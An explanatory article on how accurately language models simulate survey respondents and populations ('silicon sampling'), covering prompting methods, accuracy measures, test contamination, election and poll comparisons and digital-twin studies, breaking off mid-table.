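# How accurately language models simulate human populations, and what that means for risk

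## What does it mean for a language model to simulate a population?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can answer a survey question as a person the user describes. To simulate a human population, researchers and companies describe many people to a model, ask it the same questions for each description, and analyse the answers as if they came from a poll or an experiment. Political scientists have simulated voters this way, economists have simulated employers, and marketing researchers have simulated customers. The practice is usually called silicon sampling. Each description is a persona, and a model prompted to answer as the described person is a simulated respondent.

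Simulation is appealing mostly because it is fast and cheap. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022), in *Out of One, Many*, spent $29 on model fees for a study of how Americans describe the two main political parties. They also warned that accurate models could help someone target groups with misinformation, manipulation or fraud. Both the benefits and the danger depend on fidelity, meaning how closely simulated responses match human ones on a stated measure. A simulation can score well on one measure and badly on another, so the claim that a model "simulates people accurately" means little without a named measure.

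Three papers set out the approach. Argyle and colleagues worked with surveys of American voters and GPT-3, a model that OpenAI released in 2020. They coined the term "algorithmic fidelity" for how closely the relationships between ideas, attitudes and social background in a model's output match those in human groups. They argued that GPT-3 had absorbed the different biases of many kinds of writers from its training text, and that a suitable description could elicit the right one. Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2022), in *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, tried to reproduce classic laboratory experiments, including Stanley Milgram's study of obedience, with simulated participants. Horton, Filippas and Manning (2023), in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, proposed treating the model as *Homo silicus*, a counterpart to the *Homo economicus* of economic theory.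 The economist gives it money, information and preferences, places it in a scenario and observes what it does. Horton and colleagues see this as closer to theory than to data collection, and say any result still needs to be confirmed with real people.

### What the model computes

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. A program picks one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the step. Earlier text changes the probabilities of later text. In an example from Argyle and colleagues, "home" is far more likely than "bananas" to follow "Can you come", but less likely to follow "Can you eat". A persona placed at the top of a prompt changes the probabilities of the answer in the same way.

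A base model has learned only to predict text. Developers then put most models through post-training, which teaches them to follow instructions and give replies that users rate highly. The two kinds need different prompts. A base model continues a document, so the researcher writes the opening of one, such as a first-person life story that breaks off at "In 2016, I voted for". With a post-trained model, the researcher can just tell it to answer as a certain person.

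Post-training also affects how accurately a model simulates a population, because it pushes the model towards a single good reply, while a population gives many replies, some of them ill-informed. Aher and colleagues found that most participants simulated by the newer models they tested gave exactly the right answer when asked to estimate obscure quantities, such as the melting point of aluminium, and they suspected that post-training was the cause.

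### From personas to a population estimate

A simulation begins with a set of personas whose mix of traits matches the target population. A demographic simulation uses the simplest personas, which specify only traits such as age, sex, race and party. A digital twin is a simulated respondent built from much richer data about one real person, such as a long interview or past survey answers.

Most researchers take their personas from an existing survey of real people, and Argyle and colleagues gave the statistical reason. Write *B* for a person's background and *V* for a vote. The votes that a model produces without any persona follow

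P(V) = Σ P(V | B) × P(B), summed over all backgrounds B,

where P(B) reflects whoever wrote the training text. Internet writers are not a cross-section of the electorate. The researcher therefore replaces the model's P(B) with the backgrounds in a representative survey and asks the model only for P(V | B), the votes of people with a given background. This repairs the mix of people and nothing else. If the model has the wrong idea of how elderly farmers vote, a perfectly representative number of simulated elderly farmers will reproduce the mistake.

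In *Understanding Reliability in LLM-based Human Behavior Simulation*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) confirmed with eleven models that adding personas made the population estimate steadier from run to run but left its systematic error in place. The match with the human distribution stopped improving at around 50 to 100 personas. Simulating 100,000 respondents therefore doesn't make a poll as reliable as surveying 100,000 people would.

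Lam, Voo and Ma (2026), in *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling*, give a complete example of the procedure, using a recent model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4. They started from the 2,012 Singapore respondents in the World Values Survey, an international study of beliefs and values. They filled in a template with 14 facts about each respondent, including age, citizenship, home language, education, job, social class, religion and ethnicity. The prompt opened with an adapted version of the human interviewers' script, set the date as 2020, gave the persona, and showed the reply format. After this came eight questions about the effects of immigration and 19 about whether acts such as tax evasion or divorce are justifiable. Lam and colleagues produced 30 simulated respondents for every real one, 60,360 in all.

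They ran the whole exercise twice. In "slow" sampling, the usual method, the program sends the persona with a question or a small block of questions, records the reply, and starts afresh with the persona and the next block. "Fast" sampling puts the entire questionnaire into one prompt. Slow sampling took about 335 hours of computing and cost $604. Fast sampling took 50 hours, cost $302, and was slightly more accurate on average. Unlike a human respondent, who remembers earlier answers, the model in slow sampling has no access to its replies to previous blocks, so only the persona connects answers in different blocks.

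The last steps are weighting and aggregation. If half the personas are over 60 but only a quarter of the population is, each older persona gets a weight of 0.5 and each younger one a weight of 1.5. The researcher then adds up the weighted answers to get percentages or averages, as a polling firm would.

Every step involves choices that human polling does not. In *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, Cummins (2025) examined four of them: the model, the setting that controls its randomness or reasoning effort, the amount of demographic detail, and how the model is asked to answer on a scale. An analyst who tries many combinations and reports the one that best fits known human data will overstate how well the method works on new questions.

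### Sampled replies, option probabilities and stated distributions

Researchers have three main ways to get answers out of a model, and they can disagree widely about the same population.

The most natural method is to sample one answer per persona, so that the answers together form the distribution. How much they vary depends partly on a setting called temperature. At temperature 0, the model always picks the most likely token, so identical personas give nearly identical answers. At temperature 1, it draws tokens in proportion to their probabilities.

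A researcher can also read the model's probabilities once instead of drawing thousands of answers. If the options are A to D, the model computes a probability for each letter before it prints one. Aher and colleagues divide each option's probability by the total for all valid options, so that the probabilities sum to 1. They call that total the validity rate. A low rate means that the model was likely to write something other than a valid answer, and they advise rewording the prompt until the rate is close to 1 before looking at any results.

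In the third method, the researcher prompts the model to give the distribution of answers directly, such as the percentage of Democrats who would choose each option, instead of simulating individual respondents.

Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, compared option probabilities, stated distributions and a variant of sampling in which the model writes out 30 answers in a row. In the first test, the prompt told the model how biased a coin was and asked for a flip. The model's probabilities for heads and tails were far from that bias, while its stated distribution and its strings of 30 flips came much closer. Results were similar for opinion surveys and a survey of interest in books. On a distance scale from 0 (a perfect match) to 1 (the worst possible), GPT-4 scored 0.23 when stating distributions, 0.28 when writing out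 30 answers and 0.55 through its option probabilities. Spreading the answers equally over all options scored 0.36.

Option probabilities pile up on one or two answers, so *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) used stated distributions instead. Stated distributions still have an advantage in newer models. In *BehaviorBench*, Huang, Xie and colleagues (2026) had 20 models predict answers to a personality questionnaire from demographic traits. They measured how far along the five-point scale the simulated answers would have to move, on average, to match the human distribution. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the distance was 0.88 points when they sampled individual replies and 0.39 when the model stated the distribution. For Claude Opus 5, the distances were 0.73 and 0.36. Models with extra training on human behavioural data tended to do better when sampled.

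However, stated distributions give only the percentages for one question at a time, with no individual records. A researcher who wants to check whether the people who favour a tax also favour a subsidy, or to follow one respondent through a questionnaire, still needs sampled replies.

A fourth approach has the simulated respondent reply in free text, then converts the reply to a number. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) describes a commercial version, developed by PyMC Labs with Colgate-Palmolive, which scores each reply by how similar its meaning is to each of a set of reference statements. Across 57 surveys on personal-care products, the method's ranking of the products by purchase intent matched the human ranking about 90 percent as reliably as humans reproduce their own.

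### Four targets of accuracy

A simulated poll predicts what we would measure, however imperfectly, if we polled real people. In the sceptical commentary *Frontiers in Making up People*, Recht (2026) grants that language models are excellent at prediction but doubts that their output measures public opinion at all. Simulations can aim to predict four different things.

- **The individual's answer.** Does the simulated respondent built from Ms Tan's profile give the answer that Ms Tan gave?
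- **The distribution of answers.** Does the simulated population split across the options in the same proportions as the human one? The average is a part of this, and so is the spread.
- **The relations among answers.** Do opinions that go together in people go together in the simulation, and as strongly?
- **The treatment effect.** If a message or a policy changes people's average answer by some amount, does it change the simulated average by the same amount?

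A simulation can get any one of these right and the others wrong. Suppose a model gets the percentages right on every question in a survey but assigns the answers to respondents at random. Its answers then don't match the individuals, and the correlations between opinions are lost. A model can also get a treatment effect right while getting the level of opinion wrong, because the effect is a difference. If it places support for a policy one point too low both with and without a persuasive message, the errors cancel and its estimate of the message's effect is exactly right. A model that reproduces current opinion exactly may still fail to predict how the message would change it.

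In the Singapore study, the simulation was more accurate on some targets than on others. Its averages were off by about 0.4 of a human standard deviation, which Lam and colleagues call moderately faithful. Simulated respondents gave the same answer as their human counterparts on only about 40 percent of questions. Their opinions also generally varied too little. For example, almost all simulated Singaporeans said that benefits fraud is never justifiable, a score of 1 on a ten-point scale, while the human average was 2.5. To examine relations among answers, Lam and colleagues drew a map for each population that places two answers close together if the same people tend to choose both. The simulated map bore little resemblance to the human one, even after they rotated and rescaled it for the best possible fit.

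Models also rank differently depending on whether they are predicting individuals or matching distributions. In the comparison by Huang and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol came fourth of 20 models at predicting individuals and eleventh at matching distributions. Centaur, a model trained on the results of psychology experiments, came eighteenth at predicting individuals and second at matching distributions. Wang and colleagues found that adding detail to personas could improve predictions of individuals while making the population estimate worse.

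### Measures, and one worked example

Five measures recur in the literature.

Mean absolute error is the average size of the errors, ignoring their direction. If three simulated answers are off by 0, 1 and 2 points, the mean absolute error is 1 point. Researchers use it for individual answers and for percentages, where it is measured in percentage points.

Total variation distance compares two distributions. Take the gap between the human and simulated share for each option, add the gaps up and halve the sum:

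TVD = ½ Σ |human share − simulated share|.

The result is the share of simulated answers that would have to change for the distributions to match. It doesn't depend on the order of the options, so moving an answer from "strongly agree" to "agree" counts as much as moving it to "strongly disagree". The Wasserstein distance, which Huang and colleagues used for the personality questionnaire, also accounts for how far each answer would have to move.

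The standard-deviation ratio is the standard deviation of the simulated answers divided by that of the human answers. A value of 1 means the simulated population is as varied as the real one. Values below 1 indicate variance compression, in which simulated people differ from one another less than real people do.

The correlation of effects applies to experiments. A researcher collects the human treatment effects of many messages, simulates the same messages, and computes the correlation between the two sets of effects. A correlation of 1 means that the simulated effects have the same order and relative spacing as the human effects, but their sizes can still be wrong. For example, the correlation is still 1 if every simulated effect is exactly twice the human one. A careful study therefore also reports how large the simulated effects are relative to the human effects. If they are too large,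 the error is called effect-size inflation.

Suppose a survey question has a five-point scale, from 1 for "strongly disagree" to 5 for "strongly agree". Among humans, 20, 15, 30, 15 and 20 percent choose options 1 to 5. In the simulation, the shares are 0, 15, 70, 15 and 0 percent. Both averages are exactly 3, so comparing only the averages would suggest a perfect match, even though the simulation is missing the 20 percent of humans at each end of the scale. The total variation distance is ½ × (20 + 0 + 40 + 0 + 20) = 40 percent. The standard deviation is about 1.38 among the humans and 0.55 in the simulation, a ratio of 0.40.

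The pattern is real but exaggerated. The ratio was between 0.53 and 0.70 for the leading general-purpose models that Huang and colleagues examined in 2026. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026), a Pew Research Center study, likewise reports that simulated respondents make some answers look nearly universal and exaggerate the differences between demographic groups.

We can use the same numbers to explain why a simulation's accuracy for individuals can differ from its accuracy for populations. If four simulations had no information about the individual human respondents, each would assign its answers to them at random.

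| Simulated shares for options 1 to 5 (%) | Standard deviation | Total variation distance | Exact matches with individuals | Mean absolute error for individuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 15, 30, 15, 20 (the human shares) | 1.38 | 0 | 21.5% | 1.55 |
| 20, 20, 20, 20, 20 | 1.41 | 0.10 | 20% | 1.58 |
| 0, 15, 70, 15, 0 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 25.5% | 1.19 |
| 0, 0, 100, 0, 0 | 0 | 0.70 | 30% | 1.10 |

The simulation in which everybody answers 3 represents the population least accurately, even though it gives the best guess about each person. A developer who tunes a model only to predict individuals from little information will tend to push it towards the bottom row.

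### Floors and ceilings

Every score needs a floor for comparison, the result that a trivial method would reach. In the table, repeating the most common answer produces 30 percent exact matches, a score that sounds poor. Assigning equal shares to all the answers produces a total variation distance of 0.10, which sounds good even though the method uses no knowledge of the population.

For predicting individual answers, the usual baseline is to guess the most common answer for everyone. A harder baseline to beat is a simple regression, fitted to some respondents' answers and used to predict the others' answers from the same traits that the persona contains. If the regression does as well as the language model, the model adds nothing to a calculation that a laptop can do in a second. The comparison slightly favors the regression, because it needs human answers to the same question and the model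 does not, but it is still the relevant comparison for anyone who already has those answers.

A predicted distribution of answers should at least be more accurate than giving every option an equal share. The option probabilities that Meister and colleagues read from GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 all did worse than that. The researchers also asked crowd workers to guess how various groups had answered. On the two datasets that allowed a comparison, GPT-4's stated distributions were off by 0.20 and the human guesses by 0.25. Meister and colleagues did not find this encouraging, because people are known to be bad at guessing the views of the other political party, and nobody would accept such guesses in place of a survey.

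The ceiling on accuracy matters just as much, because people do not always repeat their own answers. When asked the same question two weeks later, some have changed their minds, some misread it and some never had a firm view. The share who repeat their answer is the test-retest agreement. If 80 percent of people repeat their answer and a simulation matches 68 percent of the original answers, its normalised accuracy is 68 ÷ 80, or 85 percent. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) lists this normalisation among the common ways of validating digital twins. A simulation with 85 percent normalised accuracy matches fewer than 85 percent of the original answers, and may match far fewer on questions where people are inconsistent.

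Test-retest agreement limits how accurately a model can predict individuals, but not distributions, because many people can switch sides between two surveys while the totals stay the same. The limit for a distribution comes from sampling error. Two sound polls of 1,000 people can differ by two points on the same question. Huang and colleagues estimated this limit by drawing repeated random samples from the human answers and measuring how far each was from the full set. On average across their tasks, the best model's distance from the human distribution was 4.6 times as large as this sampling error, which therefore could not explain much of the gap.

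A simulation's agreement with itself can't substitute for either ceiling. *Consistently Wrong* (CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026) summarises a study by Jahn, Klinke, Guhl and Murr that repeated a survey on plant-based meat alternatives in three weekly waves, with human participants and with ChatGPT, Qwen and Gemini. The simulated samples became good at reproducing their own earlier results, but not equally good at reproducing the human results.

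### Contaminated tests

Language models learn from large collections of text, which include published surveys, news reports about them, and papers describing famous experiments. A model that "predicts" a result it learned in training is recalling it, and recall doesn't help with questions nobody has asked yet. Aher and colleagues therefore required that neither the prompt nor the training data contain results from the simulated experiment, but conceded that outsiders can hardly enforce this when a company has trained the model.

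Researchers have tried several ways to avoid this problem. Aher and colleagues wrote their own versions of the materials for three of their four experiments. Horton and colleagues took a well-known question about whether a shop may fairly raise the price of snow shovels after a storm and translated it into ten languages. They also had GPT-4 write ten variants with other goods and events, and ten more designed to provoke different answers. These checks detect a model that responds only to the original wording. They are less effective when a model has learned the published finding, because it could infer from people's resentment of price rises after a snowstorm how they would feel about a price rise for sunscreen in a heatwave.

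The stronger remedy is to test the model on outcomes it cannot have seen in training. Argyle and colleagues could do this because GPT-3's training text ended in 2019, so they compared its output with voting in 2020. Such tests have become harder to arrange. Luke Hewitt, a Stanford researcher who tests models against past experiments, considers newer models difficult to vet because their training data include more recent studies and some of the models search the web (Miller 2025, *Social Science Moves In Silico*). Researchers may need to build an archive of studies that have never been online. They can also avoid the problem altogether by registering a forecast before the human data exist.

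Contamination casts doubt on a model's successes but not on most of its failures. The World Values Survey answers from Singapore date from 2022 or earlier and GPT-5.4 dates from 2026, so the model's training data may well have included some of those results, yet its simulated population was still too uniform.

Even when a model clearly matches people's answers, that result covers only the setting tested. Hullman and colleagues use the term "validate-then-simulate" for the common practice of showing that a model matches people on some questions, then relying on it for related questions where no human answers exist. They consider this reasonable for exploring ideas and choosing which studies to run, but argue that it cannot support firm conclusions, because no number of past matches rules out a systematic error on the next question.

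## How close do simulated respondents come to real polls and elections?

In the best-known early success, Argyle and colleagues gave GPT-3 descriptions of respondents to the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey. GPT-3 matched the respondents' own votes about 90 percent of the time, according to Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* (2026). The overview *AI-generated survey data* gives correlations of 0.90 to 0.94 between simulated and real votes in the elections of 2012 to 2020.

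These figures look less remarkable when compared with a simple rule that predicts people will vote for the party they identify with. The descriptions included each person's party and ideology, and most Americans who identify with a party vote for its candidate, so this rule would score highly without a language model. It can't predict how independents vote, and GPT-3 also did badly on them, which suggests that party labels accounted for much of its success.

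In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) compared models' answers with polls by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, to find out whose views a model gives when nobody assigns it a persona. Every demographic group in the polls was closer to the opinion of the whole country than any of the models was, and training on human feedback made the match worse. Prompting the models to answer as a member of a particular group did not remove the mismatch. According to Verasight's summary, the method also worked much better for majority groups, especially white people.

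Bisbee and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic replacements for human survey data*, returned to the election study with a newer model, ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo. They gave it personas with demographic and political traits and asked how warmly each person felt towards 11 social and political groups. The average ratings were close to the human ones, but the simulated ratings varied much less, and the relations between traits and feelings were often wrong. Bisbee and colleagues measured these relations with regression coefficients, which here give the difference in warmth associated with a trait, such as being a Republican, among people who are otherwise alike. *AI-generated survey data* reports that 48 percent of the simulated coefficients were wrong, many of them with the opposite sign to the human ones. A researcher who checked only the averages could have drawn false conclusions about which kinds of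 people dislike which groups.

The same prompt also gave different results over three months. Human survey results vary over time because opinions change and each sample contains different people, while simulated results can vary because a company has updated its model.

Small changes to the prompt can matter just as much. Kennedy, Shor and Austin (2026) gave models the same facts about each respondent in the same words, and found that changing only the order of the facts could move the estimate of public opinion by ten points or more. A pollster can't correct this error by weighting, because nothing about the facts favours one order over another.

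### Familiar questions and new ones

Verasight has published several tests of silicon sampling since 2025. The company sells surveys of real people, so it has a commercial interest in showing that simulated ones fail. Its conclusions deserve more trust when researchers outside the company have reached them too.

For its first report, Verasight compared 1,500 simulated responses with 1,500 real ones and weighted both sets the same way. FlowingData's *Real polling asks real people unlike synthetic sampling* (2025) reports that the simulated percentages for approval of President Trump and voting intention in congressional elections differed from the real ones by 4 to 23 points, depending on the model. Even the best model overstated disapproval of Trump. The simulated respondents almost never answered "don't know", though about 3 percent of the humans did.

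Errors were larger within demographic groups. They averaged about 8 points for the main subgroups, but estimates of Trump's disapproval among Black respondents were off by as much as 15 points, and the error for one very small group reached 30 points.

GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model, was the most accurate of the five OpenAI models in the original test. Two stronger models that OpenAI released while Verasight was finishing the report, o3 and GPT-5, both did worse. For *Synthetic Sampling Report II*, Verasight had GPT-5 reason step by step and gave it information about turnout and the person's attitudes. These changes did not reliably improve accuracy and sometimes reduced it. On immigration attitudes, the simulation was off by 11.3 points. Verasight concluded that the simulation could approximate answers to the most common poll questions but failed on most new ones.

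In December 2025, Verasight invited pollsters and market researchers to submit test questions, to avoid favoring hard ones by choosing them itself (Morris and Leff, *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?*). The company put the questions to 2,000 American adults and to a simulated sample with the same demographic traits. The simulation failed to reproduce the pattern of human answers on either political or non-political subjects.

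Morris, Leff and Enns (2026), in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, copied four popular industry approaches. The simulation was off by 2.1 points on Trump approval and by up to 12.8 points on newer questions. Pollsters ask about Trump approval constantly and newspapers report the results every week, so the model may have been recalling published ratings.

Morris and colleagues also increased the number of simulated respondents from 500 to 5,000, which reduced the average error from 6.8 points to 6.7. If the error had come from random sampling, a sample ten times as large would have cut it to roughly 2 points. Nearly all of it was systematic, as in the tests by Wang and colleagues.

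Errors within parties were also larger than the 6.6-point error for the whole sample. The simulated answers were off by 13.8 points for Democrats, 11.7 for Republicans and 10.4 for independents. The model pulled every group towards an even split, so when the parties leaned opposite ways, their errors partly cancelled. Suppose that 90 percent of Democrats and 10 percent of Republicans oppose a policy, and that the parties are equally large. A simulation that gives 76 and 22 percent is wrong by 14 points for Democrats and 12 for Republicans, but its overall figure of 49 percent is only one point below the true 50. Anyone who used it to plan a message for Republicans would think the party had more than twice as many opponents of the policy as it does.

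### Fourteen Senate races

Verasight's report on the 2026 Senate elections is the most demanding of these tests, because Verasight froze its forecasts for 14 competitive races five weeks before the vote.

Verasight began with a table that divided the American population into 21 million cells, each a combination of traits in a particular place. It adjusted the table to match the 2024 election results and Pew's 2026 figures for how many people identify with each party. It then drew 1,000 personas for each state and used GPT-6-sol, one of OpenAI's most capable models, to estimate the probability that each persona would vote for each candidate. For comparison, it averaged the human polls available in each race on the same day.

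Verasight scored both forecasts on the margin between the two main candidates, using preliminary returns from two days after the election. It used the root-mean-square error, which is the square root of the average squared error and gives large misses more weight than the mean absolute error does. For example, errors of 2 and 10 points have a mean absolute error of 6 but a root-mean-square error of 7.2.

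| Senate races, 2026 | Simulated voters | Polling averages |
|---|---|---|
| Root-mean-square error of the margin (points) | 8.3 | 6.4 |
| Average lean towards Republicans (points) | 5.7 | 3.8 |
| Error that remains without the lean (points) | 6.0 | 5.1 |
| Winners called correctly, out of 14 | 9 | 10 |

The third row follows from the first two, because the squared error equals the squared average lean plus the squared variation around it. Almost half of the simulation's squared error came from its average lean toward Republicans. Without that lean, simulated voters and human polls would have been less than a point apart.

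This makes the polls' advantage real but modest. The 14 races are also not fully independent tests, because a forecast that misjudges the national mood will be wrong in the same direction almost everywhere. In a year when the mood moved the other way, a simulation with a Republican lean might have beaten the polls. Calling one more winner correctly is also weak evidence, since a single close race could reverse that result.

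Human polls also underestimated the Democrats, who gained nine seats. *Best and worst pollsters in GOP midterms bloodbath* (Stevenson, 2026) ranked five polling organisations by their last surveys in six toss-up races. Their mean absolute errors ranged from 2.10 points for the *New York Times* and Siena to 7.15 for Emerson, and every miss of more than 5 points understated the Democratic vote. These figures are not directly comparable with Verasight's, which cover more races and an earlier date, but they show how accurate a good human poll can be just before an election. Pollsters can detect late changes of mind by surveying voters again in the final week, whereas rerunning a simulation with the same model and personas will produce much the same numbers unless somebody adds the latest news to the prompt.

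The lean may have come partly from the population table. Adjusting it to the 2024 results makes it reflect a year in which Republicans did well, and the model then has to predict who has changed their mind since. Verasight found the largest errors among young voters, independents who lean to neither party, and people who did not vote in 2024. Party and past votes are least useful for predicting what these people will do next. GPT-3 also did poorly with independents in the study by Argyle and colleagues, so the weakness has persisted across several generations of models.

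An error of 8.3 points on the margin means the typical error in a candidate's share of the vote was about 4 points, because each point that moves from one candidate to the other changes the margin by two. The simulations did worse on immigration and on newer questions. Verasight describes elections as arguably the best case for the method. Elections have two main options, party predicts most people's choices, and the population table already contains the last result.

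### Do simulations exaggerate or understate group differences?

In Pew's own test, published in September 2026 as *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, Smith (2026) reports that simulated surveys of digital twins estimated the public mood poorly and were especially prone to error for Republicans and Black adults. The results also changed with the choice of AI model. Pew reached much the same overall verdict as Verasight. It is not a neutral judge either, since it is known for its human surveys and considers speaking to the public essential to measuring opinion.

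However, Pew and Verasight seem to disagree about differences between demographic groups. Pew found that simulated respondents exaggerate them. In the Senate test, Verasight compared its simulated voters with the CNN Voter Poll, a survey of real voters, and found that the simulation understated them. The simulated differences were generally in the right direction, with a correlation of 0.79 with the human differences.

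The studies differ in their personas, models and questions. Pew simulated particular people and compared their answers with those in opinion polls. Verasight simulated voters from a population table, used a single model, and asked about one choice between two candidates. Richer personas can't fully explain the difference in results, because Morris and colleagues also tested digital twins and found that the model understated the differences between the parties.

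How a model errs within each group may matter a lot. It can give nearly everyone in a group the group's most common answer, or it can move every group towards the middle. The table shows how each error changes the gap between two groups, A and B, on a yes-or-no question.

| Real support in A and B | Real gap | Everyone gives the group's most common answer | Each group moves halfway to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
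| 80% and 30% | 50 points | 100% and 0%, a gap of 100 | 65% and 40%, a gap of 25 |
| 80% and 60% | 20 points | 100% and 100%, no gap | 65% and 55%, a gap of 10 |

Hedging always shrinks the gap between the groups. Giving everyone the most common answer doubles the gap when the groups have opposite majorities and removes it when they have the same majority. Pew's finding that some answers became nearly universal fits a model that repeats the most common answer. The even splits that Morris and colleagues found fit hedging.

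The way a researcher converts a model's answers into votes can change how divided a simulated group appears. Verasight recorded probabilities, so a persona with a 65 percent chance of voting Democratic counted as 0.65 of a Democratic vote. If it had instead taken the single most likely answer at temperature 0, the same persona would have counted as one full Democratic vote, and a group of such personas would have been unanimous.

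Accuracy also depends on the subject of the question. In *When LLMs Speak for Groups*, Ratto (2026) gave three leading models personas and tested them on ten surveys from the United States and Canada, covering subjects from health and crime to technology and values. The models exaggerated group differences on some topics and compressed them on others. They erased differences in people's reports of their own circumstances, such as their access to services, but exaggerated differences by education, sex and race on other questions. Two models sometimes misrepresented the same group in different ways on the same question.

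Pew and Verasight can therefore both be right. Their results most likely conflict because they covered different subjects and recorded answers differently, but it would take an experiment that varied one at a time to determine how much each contributes. Scaling all of a simulation's group differences by the same factor can't fix it, because a correction that would help with a Senate race could make the results for a health care question worse. A later section covers why models flatten and stereotype people.

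### Which questions and groups do simulations predict well?

The models that Ratto tested predicted particular groups' answers less accurately than a very simple baseline, which gives every group the survey's average answer. Like a regression, this baseline uses human answers that the models did not have, so a model could get every group difference right and still do worse than the baseline by getting the overall level of opinion wrong. But the models also rarely identified which groups differed most. A researcher who already has a poll's overall result would usually do better to assume that every group matches it than to ask one of these models how the groups differ.

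Accuracy also varied with social position. Ratto found larger errors for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities. Verasight's first report and Pew's study, which used different models and methods, also found poor results for Black Americans, making this one of the more secure findings in this literature. The evidence on political parties is less consistent. Pew found Republicans particularly hard to simulate, but Morris and colleagues found larger errors for Democrats.

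Kennedy and colleagues found that the models were also substantially less accurate for people with unusual combinations of traits, such as Black Republicans. This weakens the case for simulating people whom pollsters struggle to reach, which is where some researchers and journalists had suggested the method would be most useful. An ordinary national poll may include only a handful of Black Republicans, so a cheap way to add a thousand more would be valuable if their answers were realistic. Kennedy and colleagues still consider the models impressive compared with other sources of artificial survey data, given how little effort they take to use.

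Most of this evidence comes from the United States, where there are many polls and two parties organise much of public opinion. The Singapore study by Lam and colleagues suggests that the problems are not limited to American politics. It found fairly accurate averages but unreliable relations among answers, as Bisbee and colleagues had found in American data with a much older model.

Simulated respondents do best on national totals for questions that pollsters ask often, such as approval of the president, and on the votes of people with firm party loyalties. On these, the better simulations come within about 2 to 4 points. On new questions, errors above 10 points are common enough that a simulated result can't show which side has the majority unless opinion is lopsided. Estimates for minorities, independents and people with unusual combinations of views are even less reliable, and human surveys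 to check them against are the hardest to obtain.

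## Can a model stand in for a particular person?

A digital twin is supposed to answer as one actual person would, not as a typical 60-year-old Republican woman in Ohio would. To test a twin, researchers need that person's own answers, ideally from two occasions so they can also measure test-retest agreement.

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) simulated 1,052 individual American adults in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. They first published the study as "Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People" and used OpenAI's GPT-4o for the simulations. For the latest version, from late 2026, they rebuilt the simulations with Claude Opus 5.5, a much newer model from Anthropic, and kept the older ones for comparison.

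### Two hours of interview and a retest

A survey firm recruited the participants to match quotas for age, gender, race, region, education and party. Each participant first spent about two hours talking to an AI interviewer, which read scripted questions and improvised follow-ups. The script came from the American Voices Project, an existing interview study of life in the United States, so the researchers could not tailor it to their own tests. The script covers a person's life story, family, work, health, money, religion and politics. Participants spoke about 6,500 words on average.

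The participants then answered the core questions of the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes and circumstances. They also completed a questionnaire on the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism), played five economic games for real money and took part in five published experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

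Park and colleagues built five simulations of each person. The demographic simulation used only age, gender, race, party and ideology. Another used a short paragraph the person had written about themselves. The other three used the person's survey answers, the interview transcript, or both.

An interview can directly reveal a person's survey answers. The researchers therefore used a language model and human reviewers to check all 54,694 pairings of survey and interview questions. They dropped 27 survey questions that nearly duplicated something in the interview, leaving 150 for the main test. With the duplicates included, the interview simulation would have scored 72.4 percent instead of 69.4. Simulations that used survey answers never had the answer they were predicting, but they did have answers to related questions. For example, a model predicting someone's view of sex before marriage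 could use that person's view of sex between teenagers.

### Accuracy between floor and ceiling

The demographic simulation matched 60.4 percent of people's survey answers, only slightly more than the 59.3 percent matched by giving everyone the sample's most common answer. People repeated only 79.5 percent of their own answers two weeks later. Dividing by that figure gives a normalised accuracy of 76 percent for the simulation and 75 percent for the most common answer.

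A more informative figure is how much of the distance from floor to ceiling a simulation covers:

(accuracy − floor) ÷ (ceiling − floor).

The demographic simulation, at 60.4, covers about 5 percent of the gap between 59.3 and 79.5. The simulation with both interview and survey data covers about 67 percent.

| Method | Answers matched | Divided by the ceiling | Distance from floor to ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
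| Most common answer for everyone | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Self-written paragraph | 59.7% | 75% | 2% |
| Demographics | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Survey answers | 69.3% | 87% | 50% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Interview and survey | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| Interview and survey, fine-tuned model | 75.2% | 95% | 79% |
| The same people two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

The fine-tuned model is Qwen3.5-27B, a smaller model with downloadable weights. Park and colleagues trained it on other participants' data, including their answers to the test questions. Fine-tuning on demographics alone reached only 62.2 percent, so most of the gain came from knowing more about each person. Decision trees, an older machine-learning method, reached 72.6 percent using survey answers and demographics. They had also learned from other participants' answers to the test questions, unlike the prompted simulations.

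The 2024 version became known for the 85 percent normalised accuracy of its GPT-4o interview simulation. On the 150 questions that remain after the screening, that simulation matched 65.6 percent of answers, which is 83 percent of the ceiling but only 31 percent of the distance from floor to ceiling. GPT-4o's demographic simulation matched 56.2 percent, below the floor, yet its normalised accuracy was still 71 percent.

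The personality results follow the same pattern. On a scale from 1 to 5, the demographic simulation's mean absolute error was 0.65, no better than assigning everyone the average score. Interview and survey data reduced the error to 0.47, about halfway to people's own retest error of 0.30.

### Eight distortions

A population of individually accurate twins can still be unrealistic. Park and colleagues measured eight distortions that earlier researchers had found in simulations, and calculated how much of the gap between the demographic simulation and real people they closed by adding interview and survey data.

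| Distortion and measure | Demographics | Interview and survey | People | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased averages: typical error, in human standard deviations | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0 | 50% |
| Variance compression: standard-deviation ratio | 0.70 | 0.87 | 1 | 57% |
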